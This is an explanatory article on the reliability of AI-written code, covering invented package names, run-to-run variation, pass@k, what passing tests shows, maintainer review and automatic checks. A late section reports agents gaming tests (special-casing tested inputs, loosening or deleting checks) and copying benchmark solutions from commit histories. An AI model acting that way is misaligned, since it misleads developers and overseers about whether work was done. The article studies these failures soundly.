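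If models invent 4% of the packages they name, and somebody registers 1% of the invented names within six months, then about one package mention in 2,500 would lead to a newly registered package, assuming the registered names come up as often as the others. Most of those packages are not known to be malicious, so the risk from any one suggestion is very low. But models suggest an enormous number of packages, and a single bad installation can do far more damage than a wrong shipping fee. Willison is right that invented names cause less everyday trouble than code that runs and does the wrong thing. Still, "least dangerous" is too strong for packages, because an invented name can, in rare cases, lead to a security breach instead of an error message.

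### Agents that can look names up

The models Churilov tested answered from their training alone, while many developers now use agents that can search a registry or run an install command. Access to real package names can help, though not always by much. When Djire and colleagues added retrieved information to each request, the average rate of invented Python packages fell from 24.7% to 11.5%. Zheng and colleagues tested three models in Rust, adding the names of five relevant crates and some advice about the standard library. The rate fell by one or two percentage points for two models and rose slightly for the third.

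Agents don't always look things up, however. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two agents on 60 tasks that called for a package but didn't name one. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus chose an out-of-date version of a package in 29% of runs and DeepSeek did in 39%. Out-of-date versions can contain security holes that newer releases have fixed.

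The results depended heavily on the tools for each language. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used install commands, which fetch the current version from the registry, and no run ended with an outdated version. An install command also fails if the package does not exist, so the agent gets the error message that Willison's argument relies on. For Java, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, has no install command. Both agents wrote the version from memory in all 30 runs, and it was out of date every time.

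The agents did not always use current information when they had it. In one run, DeepSeek found the latest release of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability". In other runs, a checking tool directed it to a release newer than its training data, and it treated this as a possible attack. It once stated that a real version did not exist. An instruction can also stop an agent from checking the registry. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without searching the registry, it complied, and only the separate checking tool blocked the change.

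None of this shows how often agents invent packages. Sharma and colleagues built their tasks around the most downloaded packages in each ecosystem, whose names models are least likely to get wrong, and Churilov did not test agents. An agent that installs packages as it works will probably leave fewer nonexistent names in the finished code than a chat model would. But it may install a hostile package within seconds of inventing the name, before anyone can read it.

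## Why does the same request produce different code?

Someone who sends a model the same request twice may get two programs that behave differently. Much of the difference comes from deliberate randomness in how the software picks each token. The rest comes from the servers, changes to the model, the wording of the request and, with agents, the results of earlier steps.

### Random choice and temperature

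A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors the likeliest tokens. If a token's probability is pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T it is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that after `if order_total`, a model gives `>` a probability of 60% and `>=` a probability of 40%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%, and at temperature 2 it becomes 55% to 45%. The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, where the software simply takes the likeliest token every time.

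Small chances of picking a different token add up over a whole program. If the most likely token had a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the software would pick it every time in only about 13% of programs. Many of the differences are harmless, such as calling a variable `amount` instead of `total`, but swapping `>` for `>=` in a free-shipping rule changes whether an order exactly at the threshold qualifies.

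In an early measurement, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, gave ChatGPT 829 programming problems, five times each, and ran the five programs on the same tests. This table shows the share of problems for which there was not a single test on which all five programs gave the same output:

| Problems | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
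|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming competitions) | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS (mostly interview and competition problems) | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 47.56% | 18.29% |

This is a strict measure, since one differing program out of five can prevent agreement. At temperature 1, two programs for the same HumanEval problem agreed on 67% of tests on average. But the differences often determined whether the code worked. For 39.63% of HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

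For 75.76% of CodeContests problems, the five programs ChatGPT wrote did not all agree on any test. For the other 24.24%, all five agreed on at least one test. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025) misreports that 24.24% as the share of problems for which ChatGPT gave identical solutions.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

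The same request can produce different code even at temperature 0, where the token isn't picked at random. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In Python, `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0, while `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of additions changes mainly because servers process users' requests in batches. Batch size affects how the server splits up its sums, so the same request can get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one ranks first.

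Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix made the server slower, and in a separate speed test an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The responses were prose, but a model writes code with the same calculations.

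Some services let users set a seed, a fixed starting point for the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random picks repeatable but does not remove these numerical differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the differences were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. They are therefore unlikely to change a closing bracket that the language requires, but they could change a 60–40 choice between `>` and `>=`.

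### Changes to the model and to the request

The company that runs a model can also change it without renaming it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiments for *Identical Runs, Different Results*, but point out that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

It is hard to tell from one or two programs whether an update has made a model better or worse. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. Switching three agents to a larger model from the same family raised the average score, but by less than the typical variation between runs with the same setup. Someone who compared one run of each would have ranked the smaller model higher 28% of the time.

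The wording of a request also affects the code. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) altered requests to four models at temperature 0 by adding typos, swapping words for synonyms or paraphrasing. They scored how similar the resulting programs were in structure to programs from the original request, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

Typos had the largest effect. Similarity dropped quickly and leveled off at about 0.3 once about 60% of the characters were wrong, when a person could hardly read the request. With synonyms, most of the drop had occurred by the time 10% of the words were changed. Similarity then declined slowly, ending just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and staying above 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paraphrases had a similar effect to synonyms.

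The models' code varied least on old exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, which were probably in their training data. It varied most on 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote. On those tasks, repeating the unaltered request gave a similarity of only about 0.7, and changing 10% of the text brought it below 0.5. Everyday requests are probably more like these tasks than like famous exercises. But Paleyes and colleagues compared the structure of the programs, not whether they were correct, so some of the very different programs may have worked equally well. The models are also old now. In addition, a synonym picked at random can change what a request means.

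### Explanations that contradict the code

Models often explain their code, and the explanation can vary independently of the code. When the explanation comes after the code, the model bases it on both the code and the request, so it may describe what the user asked for instead of what the code does. The shop's developer might get code that tests for `>= 50`, followed by the note "Orders over $50 ship free". When the explanation comes first, as a plan, the code may not follow it.

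In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The request was to order tasks by always choosing the shortest one waiting. The model's first program sorted all the tasks by length and ignored their arrival times. When the researchers oddly capitalized some words in the request, the model switched to a method that tracked the time and considered only tasks that had arrived.

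The new plan was closer to the request. It had the program repeat its steps while tasks remained, but the printed code never removes a finished task from the list, so the program would run forever. Someone who read only the plan would probably have approved it. One example can't show how common such contradictions are, but it shows why a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the code works. A programmer can make better use of an explanation by testing one of its claims, for instance by placing an order of exactly $50.

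### How small differences grow in an agent's work

Because an agent builds on the results of its earlier steps, an early difference can send two runs in different directions.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studies this in 60,000 runs on 500 real software problems. In one case, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed which file to search and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

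Temperature 0 delayed the first difference but did not prevent it. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The model's success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same agent software. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at both settings.

Across all combinations of model, agent software and temperature, the overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. Results for individual tasks vary more, because a task that newly fails can cancel out one that newly succeeds. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), 12% to 20% of tasks, depending on the model, succeeded in one of two identical runs and failed in the other.

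Some newer models' average scores vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on a series of changes to web applications, ran several models three times each. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, and a model with a steady average may still succeed at different tasks each time.

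### One success in several tries

Benchmarks often report a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has written n programs for a task and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. The chance that all k programs are correct, sometimes written pass^k, is

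pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 7 of a model's 10 programs are correct and someone picks three at random. There are 120 possible choices. Only one consists entirely of wrong programs, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of the three is correct, is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five consist entirely of correct programs, so pass^3, the chance that all three are correct, is 35/120, or 29.2%.

Real agents show similar gaps. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

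The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Ouyang and colleagues also object that developers are unlikely to keep asking until they get a correct program. Picking the highest-scoring attempt can also go wrong. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first excluded the runs that broke the rules, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt did.

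### Disagreement as a warning

Variation between programs can also help developers find errors. A developer can ask for the same function several times, run all the versions on the same inputs and look for different outputs. For the function that splits a bill, one version might divide 100 cents among three people as 33, 33 and 33, and another as 34, 33 and 33. They can't both be right, and the developer can tell this without knowing the correct answer. The choice of inputs matters, because the two versions would agree on 100 cents and four people.

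Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a formula. Let E be the chance that a program from the model gives the wrong output on a typical input, and D the chance that two programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most E + E. So

D ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ D/2

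If two programs disagree 20% of the time, the model's programs must be wrong at least 10% of the time.

Researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short programming problems, generating ten programs for each problem. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the problems on which a model made errors in the first set and 66% in the second, with no false alarms. Generating 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points.

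The guarantee against false alarms assumes that every input has exactly one correct output, but ordinary requests often allow more than one. If a request to split a $1.00 bill three ways doesn't say who pays the extra cent, then 34, 33, 33 and 33, 33, 34 are both acceptable. The disagreement is still useful because it reveals a decision that somebody needs to make.

### How well can a model's own uncertainty predict errors?

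Another approach, which takes less computation, is to generate one program and look at the probabilities of its tokens. But most tokens in a program are nearly certain. Suppose a 200-token program contains one choice with a probability of 60%, and all its other tokens have a probability of 99.9%. The average (a geometric mean) is about 99.6%, which barely reflects the doubtful choice. Looking only at the least likely token would reveal it, but that token might just be a variable name. *Code-MUE* (2026) similarly notes that token probabilities can fail to capture uncertainty about what the whole program does, and instead compares how programs behave when they run.

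In *Functional Entropy* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues compared the two approaches with five models and 1,711 problems. For each problem they generated one program and ten more samples, then had another model judge which samples would behave the same as the first program. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a correct program above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Python problems, the share of samples that matched the first program scored 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model. Methods based on token probabilities scored 0.55 to 0.80.

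Even at 0.85, a method puts about one in seven such pairs in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty early in the writing predicted failure much less well, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60. Klassert's classifiers scored slightly higher than agreement between samples in their best setting, but they need access to the model's hidden states.

### Why agreement is not proof

Programs can agree because they all contain the same mistake. If a model writes the faulty rounding version of the bill splitter 90% of the time, three samples will all contain it in 73% of cases, and ten samples in 35%. In those cases every comparison comes out equal, and the formula shows only that E is at least zero. Models can be consistently wrong on larger tasks too. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests how well agents improve qualities of existing code other than what it does, one agent scored 0.0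 in all five runs.

Agreement between programs is still some evidence that they are correct. Valentin and colleagues found that the average error was much lower on problems where the programs all agreed. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) proposes comparing programs from several models, which are less likely to share a mistake, and reports that this predicted correctness better than comparing programs from one model. But different models can still share mistakes, as when five of them invented the same package names. They also work from the same request, so comparing their programs won't reveal a mistake in it, such as the shop manager's "over $50".

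## How much does it show that the code passes its tests?

A program that passes its tests is more likely to be right than one nobody has tested. How much more likely depends on how many wrong programs would have passed the same tests.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose 60% of the programs a model writes for some kind of task are right. All of these pass the tests, but so do 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 60 are right and pass, and 16 (40% of the other 40) are wrong and pass. So 60 of the 76 passing programs are right, or about 79%. If p is the share of programs that are right and f is the share of wrong programs that pass, then

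P(right | passes) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This table shows the result for tests of different strength and for tasks of different difficulty:

| Wrong programs that pass | Hard task (20% right before testing) | Medium task (60% right) | Easy task (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 40% | 38% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% | 94% | 99% |
| 1% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

If every wrong program would also pass the tests, passing them doesn't change the probability that the code is correct. Passing tests that let through only one wrong program in ten raises that probability from 60% to 94% on the medium task, but only to 71% on the hard task, where it starts lower. The formula doesn't include the number of tests. For example, the faulty bill splitter would pass a thousand tests if every bill in them divided evenly.

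Agents complicate this because they usually run the tests and try again after a failure, so the developer sees only programs that pass. If an agent needed many attempts, the task was probably hard for it, and the left-hand column is the better guide. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from two older systems that searched through possible patches (changes to existing code) until one passed. For the bugs studied, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. That ratio is specific to those systems, but retrying until the tests pass always gives wrong code more chances to get through.

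### Passing code that stronger tests reject

Nobody can observe p and f directly in a real project, but researchers can run harder tests on code that has already passed. Most have used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent gets a real bug report or feature request and the code from before the developers dealt with it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, including those the developers wrote for their own solution.

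In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches by the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025, all of which had passed these tests. They had a model write more tests, first for relevant lines that the existing tests never ran, and then to catch deliberately wrong patches that the existing tests accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

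That leaves about 80% of passing patches, which is close to the 79% in the example only by coincidence. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests were too strict because they required details of the developers' own solution, so they corrected those tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15%.

In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the new code had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it couldn't detect whether the code converted other kinds of value first. Twenty-five wrong patches left out the conversion and passed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

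Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of the patches from an agent using GPT-4 were wrong but passed. The studies covered different agents and used different methods to find errors. More searching tends to find more errors, so these figures are closer to minimums than to final counts.

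Wrong patches often pass because the tests check only the place where the bug appeared. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, which changed how the function `escape()` makes text safe to show on a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change. The developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that left `urlize()` unchanged passed.

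Newer models can also write incomplete code that passes its tests. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering less common programming languages, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a patch that passed the original tests. When the researchers expanded the tests to cover behavior that the task description explicitly required, the patch failed 5 of 74 checks.

### What maintainers think of code that passes

A project's maintainers have to live with a change after they merge it, so they care about more than whether it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing).

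The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted any patch that failed them as one the maintainers would reject. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason.

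Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The adjusted gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

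The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the code was of poor quality (for example, it ignored the project's conventions), it broke other code, or it didn't solve the problem. Only the last two show that the tests missed an error in what the program does. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

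The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'.

To check whether the maintainers were rejecting patches only over finishing touches, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. By this standard, the models still scored roughly half as well as they did on the automatic tests, although about 85% of the human patches were rated at 80% or above.

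The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a review and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. METR found weak evidence that approval was rising more slowly than the automatic score, but this result depended on which models METR included.

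The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study therefore missed a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. This is a fair objection to applying the 24-point gap to current models, and no one seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026.

The closest later test is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and set the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any condition scores zero, and the rest get a quality score. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

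Some of the failures have little to do with what the program does. One task required a single new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 kept using it for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was identical, but the lines would print in different places if someone later changed where the new function prints. A test that compares outputs could not have caught this. FrontierCode's tasks are harder than those in METR's study and are scored differently, so its results can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

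A better test score may also make less difference in practice than one would expect. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared periods when developers had access to different models, using a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and five model upgrades in Claude Code. The amount of work that developers kept did not rise with benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points. The benchmarks may measure the wrong thing, or something else, such as time for reviewing, may have limited how much work got done.

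In ordinary projects, a merge decision depends on even more factors than it did in METR's study, and an unmerged fix is often not wrong. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked at 8,106 bug fixes that agents proposed on GitHub, 65% of which were merged. Among 326 fixes that projects closed without merging, the most common reason was that another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%), followed by test failures (18.1%) and incorrect or incomplete fixes (15.3%).

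### Tests that pass without the fix

A test can show that a change works only if it fails without the change. This is easy to check by running the new test on the old code. FrontierCode does this automatically and rejects an agent's tests if they pass on the old code.

Many tests in real pull requests would not meet this standard. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Such fixes are meant to make a program faster or reduce the resources it uses, and each of the 30 changed at least one test. The researchers built the program from before and after each fix, then ran the same operation 12 times per version at each of three workload sizes.

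A fix counted as successful if it clearly reduced the operation's resource use, by at least 5%, and achieved any numerical gain claimed in the pull request. Eighteen of the 30 fixes succeeded. Three helped, but less than claimed. The other nine showed no significant gain or made things worse.

The accompanying tests could rarely have distinguished these cases. For 28 of the 30 fixes, the tests ran on the old code, and for 17 of those they passed there too. Only two fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. A test that passes on both versions belongs in the top row of the table, because a pass does not change how likely it is that the fix worked. It may still help show that the fix did not break something else.

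A test can look relevant but be useless for checking performance. In a pull request to the build tool Rsbuild, GitHub Copilot added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version already did this in about 41 microseconds, so the new one could have been 2,000 times slower and still passed.

Qi and colleagues also generated their own tests for the changed lines. In 14 of the 30 fixes, these tests revealed a change in the program's behavior that the pull request didn't mention. In ten of those 14, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. For example, one fix made key lookup faster in a Java library, but the library could no longer find a key if the keys had been added in descending order. The developers later corrected this. Another fix changed code that limits how often each client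 can use a service, and once more than 1,024 clients were active, the new code let through a client it should have blocked.

These proportions may not hold for performance fixes in general. Qi and colleagues picked fixes they could build and measure reliably, which favored small, self-contained changes whose gains can easily disappear. The fixes also date from October 2025 or earlier. Test changes don't seem to have had much influence on whether projects merged a fix. In the set of 1,262 performance fixes from which the 30 came, projects merged 55% of those with test changes and 58% of those without.

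### When tests reject correct code

A test can also fail when the code is right. Suppose the shop's developer writes a test that checks for the words "Free shipping" on the checkout page. The test will fail if the agent's code shows "Shipping: free" instead.

If 20% of correct programs in the earlier example fail in this way, then out of 100 programs, 48 are correct and pass, and 16 are wrong and pass. A passing program is therefore correct 75% of the time instead of 79%. The effect on failures is bigger, since 12 correct programs now fail along with 24 wrong ones. A third of the failing programs are therefore correct, and an agent that gets such a failure may "repair" code that had nothing wrong with it.

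OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description had not mentioned.

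In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote for their own solution. That name was not in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name, or had no such function, failed immediately. In another task, the original pull request fixed three problems, but the description given to the models covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

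OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. In a small check of its own, METR found valid patches rejected in only one of 27 tasks. Its sample wasn't limited to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which may partly explain the lower rate.

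OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. The descriptions of other tasks left out requirements or pointed models toward the wrong behavior.

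The tests in both benchmarks come from real pull requests. Developers write such tests to check their own change and don't need to allow for every other way of solving the problem. This is less of a problem in an ordinary project, where agents can usually read the existing tests and use the same names, but strict tests can still cause trouble there. In *Longtail-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that made a function accept a second data format, as the task required. All three failed because of one faulty check on the original format, and passed once the researchers corrected it.

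### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. Suppose an agent misreads "Orders over $50 ship free" as including an order of exactly $50. It writes `>= 50`, then adds a test that places a $50 order and expects free shipping. The test covers a case that an ordinary test suite might have missed, but it passes because the agent made the same mistake in the test as in the code.

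More tests from the same agent won't necessarily help. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 programs are right. If half of the 40 wrong ones come from misreading the request, and the agent's tests repeat the misreading, those 20 programs always pass. Even if the tests catch every other error, only 60 of the 80 passing programs, or 75%, are right. To do better, someone has to get the expected results from another source, such as the shop's manager.

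Wu and colleagues make the same point about automatic repair, where a new test can check more of a program's behavior but still be based on the interpretation that produced the wrong patch. They give this as a reason to record where each test came from, not as a measurement of how often it happens. People can also make the same mistake in both code and tests, which is one reason some teams have a different person write the tests.

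The link between the test and the code is even closer if the expected result comes from the code itself. Many projects save the program's output in files, often called snapshots or golden files, and compare new output with them after every change. When the output changes on purpose, somebody has to update the files, and the quickest way is to run the new code and save what it prints. Updating a snapshot is often correct, but a test updated this way passes whether or not the new output is right. In the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, 30% of the test changes included adaptations of existing tests, such as a new name or an updated snapshot.

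### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent may also pass the tests without solving the problem. If it can read the tests, it can write code that returns the expected answers for only the tested inputs. If it can edit them, it can loosen or delete checks. A reviewer can spot a deleted test fairly easily in the pull request, but special treatment of a few inputs is harder to see in a long change.

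Faulty code could pass its tests before language models existed. Wu and colleagues describe a re-examination of early automatic repair systems, which found patches that passed the tests but broke the program's functions. Some test setups checked only a weak substitute for the correct output. In the setup for the language PHP, the patched program even helped determine whether its own tests passed.

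Much of the clearest evidence on language models comes from benchmarks, where the solution often already exists somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the newer version of FrontierCode scores runs zero if they consulted sources containing the solution.

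A model can also reproduce a solution from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had such a parameter. The code may have been good, but passing the tests is weak evidence of how the model would do on a task whose solution was not in its training data.

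Yu and colleagues suggest that training may be one reason why so many passing patches were incomplete, since companies reward models for code that passes tests. That is plausible, but their results show only that the patches were wrong, not why, because an agent that overlooks a case can produce the same code as one that stops as soon as the tests pass.

It is less clear how often agents tamper with tests in everyday projects. Qi and colleagues examined 472 performance fixes that included test changes. Only three removed tests, and there can be good reasons to do that. This suggests that deleting tests is rare in such fixes, but the count leaves out weakened checks and code written to suit particular tests. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests an agent could see while it worked and which ones people withheld until it had finished. An agent can't tailor its code to tests it has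 never seen, so passing those is better evidence, provided the agent had no copy of the solution and someone other than the agent decided what the right answers were.

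## Which automatic checks catch which errors?

An automatic check compares code with something else, such as a list of real packages or a rule about the right answer, and finds only the errors that this comparison can reveal. The faulty bill splitter, `[round(total / n)] * n`, passes the simplest checks because none of them tests whether the shares add up to the bill.

### Compilers and type checkers

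A type checker works out what kind of value each part of a program produces and reports parts that don't fit together. Many compilers do the same. The check usually takes seconds and needs no test inputs.

In Python, a programmer can declare that `split` takes two whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers, and a tool such as mypy or Pyright will check this. If the model had left out `round`, the tool would have reported an error, because dividing one whole number by another in Python gives a decimal. With `round`, every share is a whole number, so the tool reports no error even though three shares of 33 cents add up to 99.

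Type checkers can also catch invented functions if they have a description of the library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested this on Python code from six models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Static analysis caught between 14% and 85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of problems. On data-science questions, the type checker Pyright flagged 70% of Claude 3's faulty programs, and 61% of its flags were right. On BigCodeBench, which covers 139 libraries, it flagged only 20% of the faulty programs, and 32% of its flags were right.

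Even a correct flag can be luck, since a tool may complain about one line when the invented function is in another. The researchers therefore went through about 200 hallucinations from each set of problems by hand. They also judged how many static analysis could ever catch:

| Problems | Flagged by mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
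| DS-1000 (data science) | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex (short requests, 79 libraries) | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench (139 libraries) | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Automatic checks miss some errors because library descriptions are incomplete. One function in the numerical library NumPy accepts only a simple list, but its description leaves the type open, so a list of pairs passes the check. Other errors depend on the data the program receives, which is not available before the program runs.

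Even when a check catches an error, a model may not fix it correctly. When o3-mini repaired the failing programs that GPT-4 had written for DS-1000, the share of all GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Most of the repairs turned a crash into a wrong answer, which is harder to notice.

### Looking names up

A registry lookup reads a program's import lines, ignores the modules that come with the language and checks whether the other names exist in the registry. This takes little computation, but it can't detect an invented name that an attacker has already registered. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) therefore also considers each package's age, number of releases, author and summary. In 1,734 pieces of code from six models,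 these details produced ten flags that the plain lookup had missed, all for the same two packages. The method put the chance of a problem at only about 30%, and the researchers did not establish that either package was malicious, so a flag like this justifies inspecting a package but not blocking it.

The same idea works for functions, using a library's documentation instead of the registry. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) had two open models replace outdated Android functions in 51 pieces of code. Their tool indexes every class, function and constant in the official Android specification, then looks up each name in the new code. One model, for example, wrote `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a plausible constant that does not exist. The tool also works out which kind of object each function belongs to, because models often call a real function on the wrong object.

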